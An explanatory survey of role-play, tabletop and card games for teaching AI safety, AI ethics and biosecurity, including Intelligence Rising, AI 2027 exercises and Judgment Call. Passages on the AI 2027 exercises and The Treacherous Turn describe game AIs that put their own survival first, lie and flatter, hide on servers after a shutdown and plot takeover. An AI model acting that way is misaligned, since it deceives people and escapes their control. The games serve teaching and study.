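# Role-playing games and scenario exercises for teaching AI safety, AI ethics and biosecurity to non-specialists

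## What are these exercises, and where do they come from?

Teachers, researchers and governments use role-playing games, card games, tabletop exercises and scenario workshops to let people work through problems in AI safety, AI ethics and biosecurity without first training in those fields. Participants are given an imagined situation, decide what to do, see what follows, and then discuss what they did. Soldiers have practised this way for more than two centuries, but the AI versions are less than ten years old.

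*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes a game in Cambridge in which three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. Games in this series usually ran for four to eight turns, each representing a year or two. In every turn, the players bargained and chose some actions openly and others in secret. The person running the game then told them how the world had changed. By 2035 in this game, unemployment was 17.1 per cent, a basic income kept most people content, and China was preparing to found a small city on Mars. The New York Times reported that somebody had built artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can. The newspaper's sources were between 25 and 75 per cent confident that it was safe. A scenario is a description like this one, which the paper presents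 as plausible and not as a prediction.

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues something its makers did not intend. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) describes an extreme case, in which superintelligent systems whose aims diverge from ours gradually or rapidly make the planet uninhabitable for people. AI ethics deals more with who gains and who loses from AI systems, often ones already in use, and who is responsible for the damage. Typical cases are software that tracks people by their faces and behaviour, or that imitates a living person's voice. The Cambridge game included some of both subjects.

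Biosecurity means protection against harmful organisms, but professionals use the word in two ways. Those concerned with weapons and pandemics use it to mean preventing the release of dangerous pathogens, whether on purpose or through a laboratory accident. Farmers, vets and border officials use it to mean keeping pests and diseases out of a country, herd or orchard. A game about an engineered virus and one about foot-and-mouth disease can therefore both be called biosecurity games, though skill at one doesn't necessarily help with the other.

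### What participants do in each format

In a role-playing game, each player takes the part of a person or organisation and makes decisions in that role. In a card game, the cards describe much of the situation. Players draw events, spend resources or choose among printed options, and written rules determine most of what follows. A tabletop exercise is more like a meeting, in which participants talk through an unfolding scenario, often in the jobs they hold in real life, without deploying people or equipment.

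Wargames put players on opposing sides. Peter Perla, who wrote the standard book on them, requires that no real forces operate and that players' decisions and events shape each other; LECMgt's *Designing Public Safety Games and Tabletop Exercises* repeats his definition. A computer simulation that runs by itself is not a wargame because no people make decisions in it. Nor is an event that uses real ships and equipment, at least for staff at IDA, a US defence research institute, who would not typically call a command-post exercise a wargame. In a scenario workshop, participants instead work as one team to write or criticise several contrasting futures, and ask which decisions would work in all of them.

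People use the labels for these exercises loosely. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) class Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI, as a tabletop exercise. They sort formats mainly by effort. Decision games are at the low-effort end. Players spend an hour or two answering questions about a short prompt, and their answers usually don't affect the story. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to plan.

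Across the formats, a facilitator briefs the players, runs the exercise and leads the discussion. Adjudication means deciding what follows from a player's action, by rules, dice or the facilitator's judgement. Players in the early Cambridge games could attempt almost anything, so outcomes depended heavily on the facilitator's view of how the world works, as Avin and colleagues acknowledge. Some organisers give adjudication to a separate person or group, called a white cell, so that players have less reason to suspect the facilitator of steering the game.

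An inject is new information that the organisers introduce during play to change the situation, such as a leaked memo or a second outbreak. The debrief is the discussion afterwards, in which participants compare the game with the real world and say what they learned. In Cambridge, the facilitator used it to reveal what had stayed hidden, and players recorded where they disagreed with how an action had turned out. Parson (1996), in *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?*, gives a good reason to debrief carefully: people place too much confidence in lessons from vivid experiences like these games, even when much of what happened was a quirk of that one run.

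### From Prussian officers to AI strategy

Avin and colleagues trace serious wargames to late eighteenth-century Prussia, where officers used them to learn strategy safely. Two teams originally fought over a well-defined territory on a board. A century later, Spenser Wilkinson, a British advocate of wargames, urged his country's army to adopt them. Between the world wars, the US Naval War College played games that enthusiasts still credit with shaping American tactics in the Pacific. Bartels, who co-directs the gaming centre at RAND, a US research organisation with military roots, adds a qualification that enthusiasts tend to omit: the new ideas came from playing many times over many years, with staff changing the set-up between games and analysing the results.

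Scenario planning developed alongside wargaming. Herman Kahn and others at RAND pioneered it in the 1960s, describing several plausible but not necessarily likely futures so that decision-makers could prepare for each. The oil company Shell adopted the method, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues credit it with helping Shell do much better than its competitors in the 1973 oil crisis. That story popularized scenario planning in business, though one firm's experience in one crisis is weak evidence that the method works.

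By the 1990s some researchers were combining the two traditions on civilian problems. *A Global Climate-Change Policy Exercise* (Parson, 1996) reports a three-day trial in Austria in July 1995. Twenty-five participants, including officials, academics and people from industry, formed teams representing the European Union, Russia, China and the United States. The first day was set in 2005 and the second in 2020. On both days, the teams wrote short proposals for an international conference in the morning and negotiated in the afternoon. By evening each team had to give the organisers a statement of anything the teams had agreed and a candid directive to its own officials. The debrief took place on the third morning. The scenarios excluded major wars and global depressions, which would have pushed climate off the agenda, and any invention that would have solved the problem.

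Exercises about AI came late. In July 2017, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk tried out an unstructured role-play about AI strategy. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat this as the first version of what became Intelligence Rising. In a survey that first appeared in 2019, Avin knew of no participatory workshops on the long-term future of AI, and only a few on nearer-term issues such as self-driving cars.

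### When role-play suits a problem

To justify the method, Avin and colleagues drew up a checklist of conditions from earlier work. The first three come from a 1996 book chapter by Edward Parson, who ran the climate exercise. The last two come from J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher.

1. The key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several parties.
2. The options open to those parties are ambiguous or poorly known.
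3. Large numbers of complex organisations may have to work together.
4. People expect large changes.
5. The decision-makers are in conflict.

Armstrong's two conditions, large changes and conflict, both make outcomes hard to predict. Experts can extrapolate from experience when changes are small, but they have less relevant experience to draw on when changes are large. In a conflict, one side acts, the other reacts, the first responds, and after a few rounds nobody can work through the sequence in their head. Role-playing produces the sequence by having people take the roles and react to one another.

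The checklist leaves out a condition on which Armstrong and Parson differ. In *Role Playing*, Armstrong (2001) says there should be few parties, ideally two, because organisers struggle to match a game to a situation with many. His example is the mock party conventions that Washington and Lee University has held since 1908. In the twelve contests where he could compare them with opinion polls, the students and the polls each correctly predicted the eventual nominee eight times. Parson, by contrast, recommends role-play for problems that involve many organisations.

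Most of this disagreement comes from a difference of purpose. Armstrong wants to forecast a decision, such as whether a union will strike, so he needs a situation small enough to copy closely. Parson wants participants to notice options and connections they had missed, and he warns organisers against prediction and hypothesis testing altogether. Wargamers at the Hoover Institution are closer to Parson, holding that games can show how and why an outcome came about but do not predict what will happen in a crisis. An AI game with several governments and companies easily meets Parson's conditions but only partly meets Armstrong's. Armstrong's evidence that role-play can forecast better than unaided experts comes largely from two-party disputes, so it offers little support for such a game.

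A 2020 study by Bartels, summarised by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, sorts policy games by what their sponsors want to find out. In a system exploration game, experts reveal how they think a problem works and how it may develop. In an alternative conditions game, designers vary the circumstances and compare the players' decisions. For example, they might run the same outbreak once with a vaccine in stock and once without. In an innovation game, players search for options that break with current practice. In an evaluation game, the organisers judge players' actions against a standard. Sponsors use all four types to collect data that informs policy, unlike classes that play in order to learn.

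### Teaching players, studying players, testing a plan

Parson observes that participants in these exercises are always both inquirers and objects of study. This distinguishes the exercises from seminars and committees, where participants only inquire, and from psychology experiments, where organisers only study them. The double role makes the exercises attractive but easy to misreport. After one afternoon's game, an organiser can claim to have taught the players, learned how people make judgements, and tested a policy, but each claim needs its own evidence.

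To show that a game teaches, a teacher has to measure what players know or can do before and after play, preferably compare them with similar people who learned the material another way, and check again some months later. Avin and colleagues report that most of their players were interested in playing again, which shows that they enjoyed the game but is poor evidence that they learned from it. Bartels warns that an instructor cannot easily judge learning from role-play alone or hear every exchange, and that players may come away with errors that the game has deeply ingrained. She also thinks such games may help inexperienced audiences less, which is a concern for anyone designing them for non-specialists.

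Parson's deeper doubt, according to *Parson* (2007), a blog post on his 1996 chapter, was that using a simulation to instruct decision-makers presumes that its designers have captured the essence of the problem, and that what they captured is true, important and lasting. Those are big assumptions to make about advanced AI, where experts disagree about the basics.

Testing a claim about how people judge requires repeated games, because a single game is one observation of a very complicated event. Armstrong suggests about ten sessions, half with one description of the situation and half with another. He would have players write down the decision independently and keep any coders unaware of the study's purpose. Even with these precautions, the role affects what players decide. Armstrong cites an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which 47 pairs of people read their role instructions before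 the facts of a legal case and 47 pairs read them after. The two groups reached different outcomes. So when somebody playing the head of an AI company makes a ruthless move, it may reflect the briefing sheet more than the player's own judgement.

Parson thinks the insights from an exercise are only as good as its participants, and wants people with real expertise or authority to take part. Armstrong reports that experts and novices gave similar results in political role-plays, but acknowledges that there is little evidence on casting. If he is right, researchers could learn something about how ministers behave by watching students. They would still need to compare decisions made in exercises with real ones to establish external validity, the degree to which what happens in an exercise holds outside it.

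Testing a plan is easier in one respect, because a single run can expose a fault. In 1990 a health authority in East Anglia simulated the internal market that the British government was about to create in the National Health Service. Parson recounts that the players who bought care came under budget pressure and pushed hospitals to lower its quality, and the organisers realised that the parties would have to negotiate measures of quality in advance. A smooth run is much weaker evidence about a plan, because the scenario may have been too easy or the organisers may have wanted the plan to pass. Parson also cites the games that the Japanese navy rigged before the battle of Midway, which misled senior commanders into authorising the attack.

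After an exercise reveals a fault, somebody has to write it down, usually in an after-action report, which sets out what the exercise showed and what should change. Then somebody with authority has to make a preparedness decision, a real choice about plans, powers, stocks, staff or money before an emergency comes. Evidence that this use of exercises works therefore comes mostly from outside the game, from changed plans and, if an emergency follows, from how well those plans worked. Armstrong retells a case from the Vietnam War in which high-ranking American officers used role-play to examine the bombing of North Vietnam. They found that limited bombing would fail and that not bombing at all was better, but the president and his advisers chose limited bombing.

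## How does a role-playing game about advanced AI work?

Intelligence Rising, probably the best documented of these games, grew out of the early Cambridge role-plays. Four teams bargain and compete over the next ten to fourteen years of AI development. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies, typically Alphabet or Microsoft for one and Tencent or Baidu for the other. A session takes about four hours and has four to twelve players, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page from Avin's centre in Cambridge. Each turn covers two years, so a game lasts five to seven turns.

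Each player takes a part within their team. The 2020 rules of Avin and colleagues list eight parts: the American president and secretary of defense, the Chinese president and minister of national defense, and the chief executive and head of the AI lab at each company. Each organisation and each character had its own briefing sheet.

The facilitator tracks four resources for the teams as numbers: soft power (influence and persuasion), hard power (military force), cyber power (hacking and defending against it) and a budget. Teams draw on these resources to act, and their actions can replenish them. Research uses a separate resource called AI talent, which in later versions represents data and computing hardware as well as researchers.

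### One turn, from bargaining to results

The turn below is invented, but its moves are all examples that Gruetzemacher and colleagues give.

First the players negotiate. The players for the American government offer Alphabet resources in return for developing autonomous weapons. Alphabet's players argue among themselves and refuse. The players for China and Tencent sit at one table and plan their moves together, although the facilitator introduced them as separate teams.

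Each team then commits to its two policy actions for the turn. An action can be anything the players can think of and describe. For example, the American government issues more visas for AI researchers, Alphabet opens research hubs in Europe and Africa, and Tencent runs a recruitment drive through its popular video games. China uses one of its actions on a secret cyber operation to infiltrate Alphabet, watch its research and copy what it finds. With only two actions, a team can't address every issue. A government that spends one on an election and the other on Taiwan has none left for regulating AI during that two-year turn.

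Each team chooses its policy actions and divides its AI talent among research projects. Teams commit to their choices without seeing each other's, and the facilitator resolves all the moves together, so Alphabet can't react to this turn's intrusion in time to block it.

A team may keep a policy action or its research secret. The facilitator then works out the result in private and tells only that team. Everyone hears the public results in a "world update" at the start of the next turn.

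The facilitator decides what happens using the resource numbers, dice and a good deal of judgement. A few situations have their own procedures. If the American government tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may add a check for opposition in Congress, or compare the government's soft power with the company's to represent a court fight. After an AI treaty, the facilitator can ask each party in secret whether it will comply or cheat, and cheating is harder if the parties put effort into verification. The United States holds a presidential election every second turn, decided by a die roll with some adjustment for unemployment, the state of the economy and foreign interference.

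Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators still varied in how they decided the outcome of a nationalisation, or how safe they judged an advanced AI system to be. Two groups can therefore make the same move and get different results.

### The technology tree and the research dice

A technology tree is a chart showing which inventions depend on which. Teams begin with basic research, and each success opens up further research and new products. In the 2020 version, every product had a card listing the technology it required and its effects on the numbers in the game.

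To attempt a project, a team assigns units of talent to it and rolls one die for each. Avin and colleagues give this rule but not the score needed for success, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose the dice have six sides and a project succeeds if any of them shows a six. Each die fails with probability 5/6, so three dice all fail with probability (5/6)³, or about 58 per cent, and the project succeeds about 42 per cent of the time.

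| Units of talent on the project | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 4 | 52% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 6 | 67% |

Each unit adds less to a team's chances than the one before, but taking a unit from a rival also lowers the rival's chances. If two teams have three units each and one takes a unit from the other, its chances rise from 42 to 52 per cent and the other team's fall from 42 to 31 per cent.

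A team with six units could also split them evenly between two projects. Its chance of at least one success is still 67 per cent, and it has an 18 per cent chance of getting both. Splitting therefore makes sense if any breakthrough will do, but a team that needs one particular technology to unlock the next should put all six units into that project.

Small advantages also build up over a game. Suppose a team needs four successes to move up the tree and has seven turns, with one try per turn. It succeeds in about 33 per cent of games with three dice a turn, and in about 82 per cent with six. Under a rule like this, players have good reason to compete for talent, and Avin and colleagues say they added the mechanic to explore competition and scarcity.

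The current tree has four levels, with two kinds of system at the top. One is artificial general intelligence, which in this game means an agent that pursues goals. The other is comprehensive AI services, a large collection of specialised systems that together can do what a general agent could. The designers call both "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society about as much as farming or the steam engine did.

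The game's designers set the pace of AI progress faster than their own median estimates, partly to make players consider that AI might advance faster than they expected. They also wanted to keep the politics familiar, since a game set in 2080 would need a new world order. In 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought the sped-up technology tree had turned out surprisingly accurate, though they were judging their own design.

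### Concerns, winning and losing

New products benefit the team that makes them, but they can also raise "concerns", the rules' term for harms that the designers have written in advance, such as disinformation or the misuse of personal data. Players can act to reduce a concern. If they don't, global stability tends to fall. In one example, stability starts at 7 out of 10 and drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn because of both neglected concerns and hostile moves between the United States and China.

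This arrangement gives the companies an advantage. Alphabet gets the product, while the government has to find a policy action to deal with the consequences. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead and governments have to deal with the problems afterwards, unless governments regulate early or invest in foresight. They cite the slow regulation of cars and social media as evidence that the real world works this way. But if a player leaves convinced that governments always lag behind, that is at least partly because the designers built their own view into the game.

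Each team has victory conditions, and some outcomes make all the teams lose. A state can win by accumulating soft, hard or cyber power. Some games end before any team builds radically transformative AI because one side has gained a decisive lead in cyber power. If a team deploys such a system, it rolls to determine whether the system is safe, and an unsafe result ends the story badly for everyone.

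Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, so that one team's gain is another's loss. But all the teams can also lose together, so a team that is behind late in the game has to decide whether a rival's victory would be worse than risking everyone's survival.

In the debrief, players also compare their results with their character's goals and pick out developments that surprised them. Avin and colleagues tell them that the fast timeline is a design choice and that experts disagree about it. This seems worth doing every time, since the players have just spent four hours in a world where it was true.

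### From free play to a policy tree

For the first two years, players had very little to learn. They chose their own roles, which ranged from presidents and generals to weapons companies, advocacy groups and the United Nations. To prepare, they either met the facilitator individually for 15 to 30 minutes or did their own reading. They had to be realistic but not timid, so about one action in ten was supposed to be something they thought had only a 10 per cent chance of happening.

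The method handled a very wide range of subjects across more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. However, the games were hard to compare with one another, and the facilitator had to improvise how AI research would develop, which few people are qualified to do.

A five-day design workshop in Oxford in 2019 produced the first complete rules, with fixed teams, a technology tree and a limit on actions. According to CSER, these rules made sessions more consistent, let a wider range of people take part fully, and required less expertise from facilitators.

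The game has fewer kinds of roles than the free-form games. In those, actors who could neither do advanced AI research nor regulate it had few useful moves and rarely changed the outcome, which is a fair reason to leave them out of a game about power. As a result, though, nobody plays a worker whose job disappears or a citizen under surveillance, and Avin and colleagues list the absence of marginalised people as a shortcoming. Start-ups appear only as outside shocks, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues later conceded was a poor fit for a period in which small companies led much of the innovation.

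The new rules also made choosing harder, because players had more options as technologies multiplied. Some coped by choosing at random or taking the first research project that looked good enough. Others proposed products that weren't on the tree.

When the pandemic pushed the game online in spring 2020, the designers cut the technology tree down to two lanes. One covers language and models of how the world works. The other covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, in increasingly complex environments. The designers also added concerns and formal victory conditions. CSER says these changes were meant to keep the exercise focused on its main aims and make it easier to evaluate. Players now have fewer choices to understand, but they also see less of how one technology leads to another. Written victory conditions probably help a newcomer who doesn't know what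 Tencent wants, but they may also tempt players to focus on winning instead of considering what Tencent would do.

Playing online through Google Slides and the chat service Discord let people join who couldn't travel. Of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed from September 2020 to July 2024, eight were fully remote. The facilitators found that players in the same room were less distracted by email and came up with more creative actions. They also found it harder online to follow several video chats and a stream of private messages at once. In-person games resumed in 2022, and players opened the digital materials on laptops and phones.

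In 2023 the designers added a policy tree, which they say reflects advances in research on how to govern the most capable AI systems. If it resembles the technology tree, as the name suggests, it gives government players a set of policies to work towards. Many of these players had struggled to invent regulation on the spot. With the tree, fewer players will probably think of a policy the designers have missed. The change also made later games hard to compare with earlier ones for research, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues left games with the policy tree out of their analysis.

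Intelligence Rising still includes free-form play. CSER lists five versions: an online game, a tabletop game, an educational board game and two free-form role-plays. One of the role-plays is for large groups and the other is for AI researchers and senior decision-makers. The free-form format suits these experts because they can supply much of the knowledge that beginners have to get from the rules. Technology Strategy Roleplay, a charity founded in 2022, now looks after all five versions.

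### When somebody plays the AI

In Intelligence Rising, the teams build AI, but no player speaks for it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, does this differently in its tabletop exercise, which follows its scenario *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI systems become so good at AI research that progress accelerates dramatically.

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. It starts in April 2027 of the organisers' scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms any human programmer. China has stolen the AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so it can run its own copy. The organisers start here because they think it is the last point in their scenario that comes anywhere near a robust prediction. They expect major governments to consider extreme moves after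 that.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler, an AI researcher, describes playing the AI in one session. About a dozen people sat around a conference table. Two played the American president and his chief of staff, and one man represented the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. The facilitator, from the AI 2027 team, kept AI progress to the scenario's timetable, so players couldn't speed it up with lucky dice rolls for research, as they can in Intelligence Rising.

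Adler first had to roll dice to set the values of his character, an AI, because the organisers think nobody yet knows how to make an AI reliably want what its makers intend. The dice gave him an AI that wasn't evil but, if forced to choose, would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity. He then had to pursue those values as the AI grew more capable each round.

This makes misalignment, an AI having aims its makers didn't intend, much more concrete than a failed safety roll at the end of a game. The AI can bargain, flatter and lie, and the other players have to decide whether to trust it. The weakness is that a human has to do the AI's thinking. Adler points out that his plans were probably all worse than a superintelligence's would be. The AI may lose only because the person playing it ran out of ideas.

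One way around this is to let the players judge the ending together. In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a participant recalls a Washington exercise, also based on AI 2027, in which an AI went openly rogue and the players reached an international agreement to unplug all the servers. Securing everything took them a few months, and by then a very intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The group largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everybody else, and counted the game as a loss. Nobody had played that part out, so the loss reflects the beliefs of the AI thinkers and former officials in the room and is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

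The AI Futures Project has run more than 30 of these exercises. Most end with superintelligence, every one includes cyberattacks, and a few have escalated into a third world war. More than a dozen exercises informed the AI 2027 scenario, and the exercise now starts from that scenario, so these endings are not independent support for it.

*Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* is a call for a developer to build a version without a facilitator. Language models would play the other characters, and the organisers hope that millions of people will eventually play. One reader interested in the job complained that the AI 2027 summary contained very little about the game's mechanics. Anyone who wanted to rebuild Intelligence Rising would have more information to work from.

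*The Treacherous Turn is finished! (AI-takeover-themed tabletop RPG)* (Kokotajlo, 2023) describes The Treacherous Turn, a 2023 tabletop role-playing game in which the players together act as a misaligned AI in the modern world, while the person running the game controls the humans trying to stop it. Kokotajlo, who now directs the AI Futures Project, thinks it is useful to look at AI safety from the attacker's side. Several players working together may also come up with better plans than Adler could alone, but they get no practice at governing AI.

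### A half-hour game in Berlin

Most newcomers won't spend four hours finding out whether they are interested. *AI Risk Scenario Roleplay* (Milli | Martin, Allgaier and __nobody, 2023) advertised a much shorter game at the Chaos Computer Club in Berlin on 27 November 2023. Allgaier had come across the game on an AI governance course, developed it further and run it twice at a conference, with about 35 people each time.

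It is 2030, and OpenAI wants to train a model that would beat people at almost every mental task and cost ten dollars an hour. Most experts see no sign that the model is misaligned, but they can't guarantee that it is safe. With permission, the company would start training in two weeks and deploy the model in six. The White House calls a five-day summit to agree on a response. The roles are the American president, the head of an AI company, a leading AI safety expert, a spokesperson for a G7 working group on regulation, and the head of the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service.

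The timetable allowed five minutes for an introduction, ten to choose a role and read the briefing, thirty for play in groups of about five, and five to wrap up. Players could stay afterwards to talk or play again. The organisers acknowledged that China and rival companies were missing, which kept the groups small enough for everyone to take part. Because the model doesn't exist yet, players only have to argue about whether to permit it, not play a superintelligence or decide what it would do.

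### What a player new to AI has to bring

The Berlin game requires the least knowledge, and the organisers welcomed complete beginners. It does take some nerve, because a player has ten minutes to get into a role such as head of the National Security Agency and then plays it without a teammate. For people very new to the subject, the organisers recommended either an article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours or a summary of the *Most Important Century* essays. Both argue that advanced AI could be enormously dangerous, so a newcomer who does the reading arrives having heard mainly one side. The five-minute wrap-up is too short to correct much of that, though Allgaier, who says he is no expert, did invite some people with more expertise.

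In the AI Futures Project's exercise, beginners start in the middle of a crisis. They must quickly understand why an AI programmer matters and what stealing a model's weights means, and act on this within half an hour. Past participants include researchers at leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists, and Adler says players drew on their experience in fields such as AI and national security. A congressional aide who knows little about AI could still make a convincing chief of staff. Playing the AI is much harder, because that player has to invent strategies that the others have to take seriously.

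*AGI Animals Wargame* shows how careful casting can help. Sentient Futures, a group concerned with animals, adapted the AI 2027 exercise to four rounds over three hours. It gave participants roles that matched what they already knew, so a player new to AI could still understand what a meat company would worry about. The roles included animal agriculture companies, alternative-protein companies, campaigners, funders and the media, as well as governments and AI labs.

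Intelligence Rising requires the widest range of skills. Players have to choose research, invent policies, bargain, and remember what they are hiding from whom. Teams are most often two or three people, so a beginner can get help from a partner. Avin and colleagues found that many players had some idea of an American president's goals and powers, but not those of a technology executive or the head of an AI lab. They say a good facilitator can explain the basics, but that everyone gets more from the game if players arrive with some background.

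There is little experience of running the game with players who don't know much about AI. At least 39 of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed included some people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. But knowing about AI wasn't enough to play every role well. Even American players had trouble switching from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one after an election. Players, most of them from the United States and Europe, were also much more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, though the facilitators doubt that their portrayals of Western leaders were any more accurate.

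## How do games teach AI ethics?

Intelligence Rising and similar games are about who will control advanced AI. Games about AI ethics usually start with something smaller, such as a delivery robot or a chatbot that tutors teenagers, and players discuss whom it might hurt. Most need little adjudication, because the players learn mainly by talking to each other. Designers start the conversation in three main ways. Players can speak for somebody the technology affects, draw cards that combine a technology with a person or event, or argue a dilemma in front of the others.

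### Taking somebody's part in Judgment Call

Judgment Call is a card game for teams that make technology. Stephanie Ballard, Karen Chappell and Kristen Kennedy designed it around Microsoft's ethical principles and published it in 2019. *Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026) divides the game into four stages of 10 to 15 minutes each.

In *Judgment Call The Game*, players first list everyone the software might affect, including direct, indirect and excluded stakeholders. Suppose the software ranks job applicants. A recruiter who uses the ranking is a direct stakeholder. An applicant who never sees the software but may lose a job because of it is an indirect one, and anyone who can't apply online is excluded.

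Each player then draws a stakeholder, an ethical principle and a rating, and writes a review of the product as that person. A player who draws the applicant, fairness and a low rating might write, "I spent four years looking after my mother, and your software treated me as if I'd done nothing." The team looks for recurring complaints in the reviews, picks the most pressing problems and proposes remedies, which can be changes to policy as well as design.

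The rating card is important because it lets players argue for an opinion without having to defend it as their own. An engineer who is proud of the software may have to write the angry review, and a colleague who dislikes it may have to explain why somebody would be grateful for it.

Microsoft's *Responsible Innovation*, which announced the game's release in a toolkit for product teams, compares moral imagination to a muscle that takes time to build, which suggests that a single session won't do much.

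A deck built on a company's own principles can also narrow the discussion. *Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) cites a satire about a system that turns elderly people into nutrient slurry while remaining fair, accountable and transparent. A player who draws the "fairness" card will probably ask whether the software ranks applicants fairly, but may never ask whether a company should use software to rank people at all.

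### One round of What Could Go Wrong?

Nikolas Martelaro and Wendy Ju modelled What Could Go Wrong? on party games such as Cards Against Humanity, in which players match answers to a prompt. Four or five people play with Prompt cards, which name an automated technology, and Response cards, which name a kind of user, an event or an unusual circumstance. The cards in the round below come from the game, but the conversation is invented.

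Ana is the Card Czar, who leads the discussion and doesn't play a Response. The Prompt is "autonomous food delivery". The other four players each play a Response from their hands: "blind user", "random crashes", "non-consenter infringement" and "locusts".

Ana starts with "blind user". The player who chose it was thinking of a customer who can't find the robot at the kerb. Somebody else had imagined a blind pedestrian tripping over it. The pedestrian never ordered anything, so she wouldn't show up in the company's customer surveys. This leads the group to discuss "non-consenter infringement", because the robot also films everybody it passes without their consent.

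"Random crashes" might mean software failures or collisions, and the players discuss both for a few minutes. They laugh at "locusts", then someone asks what the robot does when anything, including snow, covers its sensors, and whether the company would send a cyclist out in the storm instead. When the group is ready to move on, Ana picks "blind user" as the winning card and they draw another Prompt.

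Players didn't have to justify bringing up locusts, because nobody was proposing them as a serious risk. Someone who raises an unlikely harm in a product meeting usually has to justify it.

### Arguing a dilemma

*Dialogue Game-Based Learning for AI Ethics Education* (So and Kim, 2024) presents the card game AI Ethics Dilemmas as an alternative to "dogmatic instruction". Players take positions on AI scenarios and explain their moral reasoning. According to Seo and colleagues, players compete to give the most persuasive ethical argument.

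A good dilemma makes players give reasons they can usually leave unstated. *AI in Research* (RAI Team, 2026) describes a Czech edition of a different card game, in which one dilemma is whether to submit a manuscript that a language model conceived and wrote. A player who says no has to decide what is wrong with submitting it. Perhaps it deceives readers, or perhaps nobody has checked the work. If the problem is deception, an opponent can ask whether disclosing the model's role on the first page would solve it.

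So's group has continued in this direction. *Dilemmas in AI Ethics*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues, describes The Desk, a digital game in which three players work at a newspaper's editorial desk and have to reach decisions together. *Productive Discussion Moves in Groups Addressing Controversial Issues*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), analyses undergraduates' conversations about AI dilemmas to find out what makes such discussions productive, since most earlier research on that question dealt with science and engineering subjects.

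### Who may raise an objection?

Widder and colleagues tested the game What Could Go Wrong? on people who talk about AI ethics at work. They borrowed the phrase "license to critique" from research on environmental standards to describe having permission, in practice, to raise a concern that the official guidelines don't mention. They wanted to know who has this license in ordinary meetings, and what happens to it during a game.

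The researchers couldn't easily watch the meetings, and many of the teams they approached were reluctant to give access, saying the work was sensitive. Instead they recruited 16 people in four existing groups to play the game. Two teams came from an American technology company and one from a European streaming company. The fourth group were activists campaigning against policing and prison technology in their city. Each group played for an hour and a half and got through three to eight rounds, the company teams online and the activists in person. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players individually, for 34 minutes on average, and asked how the game compared with their usual discussions.

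The company staff described many reasons for keeping quiet at work. One woman, whose colleagues had told her she was too negative, was saving her disagreements for the issues she felt most strongly about. Another found it hard to speak up in large meetings while people in the chat praised the amazing new technology.

When people raised an objection, their colleagues more often called it out of scope than false. When someone mentioned the climate impact of language models, nobody wanted to hear it because management had already told the team to use them. Engineers dismissed some harms as edge cases that would never happen. Discussions moved quickly to technical fixes, and at least one person thought ethics was a job for specialists.

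Participants' confidence also depended on who else was in the room. One without an engineering background said that when an engineer with 20 years' experience seemed wrong, she wondered whether she was the one mistaken. One of the activists said she would feel uncomfortable raising concerns among people who build AI.

During the game, players talked about a wider range of harms. One recalled that delivery apps had put the juice seller on her street corner in India out of business. Another brought up the surveillance software on company laptops, and said she wouldn't have done so with managers present. The "random crashes" card led a man to tell his teammates that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. He had never told them before, even though they built physical systems together and often discussed safety.

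Some players also changed their minds about their colleagues. One had avoided talking about job losses with some teammates because she assumed they weren't interested, and was glad to hear them think aloud. Another said she learned from the game "who my allies are in this fight".

The game did not change the hierarchy at work. Players felt free to speak because nothing they said could affect a real product or, as one put it, next month's pay. A participant who had seen other training based on hypothetical cases said people became defensive once discussion turned to their own projects. She also expected resistance if a company required the game before a product launch. The only company team that played with its manager said it could speak freely, but its members evaluated ethics for a living and considered one another peers.

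Widder and colleagues conclude that such games are unlikely to change products directly but may help critics find each other. Martelaro, who designed the game, co-wrote the study, so the researchers probably weren't biased against it. But they relied on what people said after a single session. They didn't track any products or check whether the new allies ever did anything together, so both conclusions are still guesses. The study is also a poor guide to how beginners would react, because all the groups had discussed AI ethics before and 14 of the 16 players had postgraduate degrees.

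### When software joins the discussion

Judgment Call needs someone to run it, and a teacher with fifteen groups can't sit with all of them. Seo and colleagues, mostly at KAIST in South Korea, built an online version in which a language model, GPT-4o, runs the session and plays three of the participants.

Forty-five science and engineering undergraduates, none in their first year, took part in groups of three strangers. Each group discussed by text with three AI characters. Yeon-Su Song, a social welfare student, worried about people others overlook. Hoon Park, a philosopher, stressed duties and worst cases, and Mu-Young Lim, an engineer, wanted practical solutions. The students knew that all three were AI. They played engineers designing a smart contact lens that records what its wearer sees, an idea from the television series *Black Mirror*. An AI facilitator assigned turns, kept time and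 summarised the ideas as the group worked through Judgment Call's four stages in about an hour.

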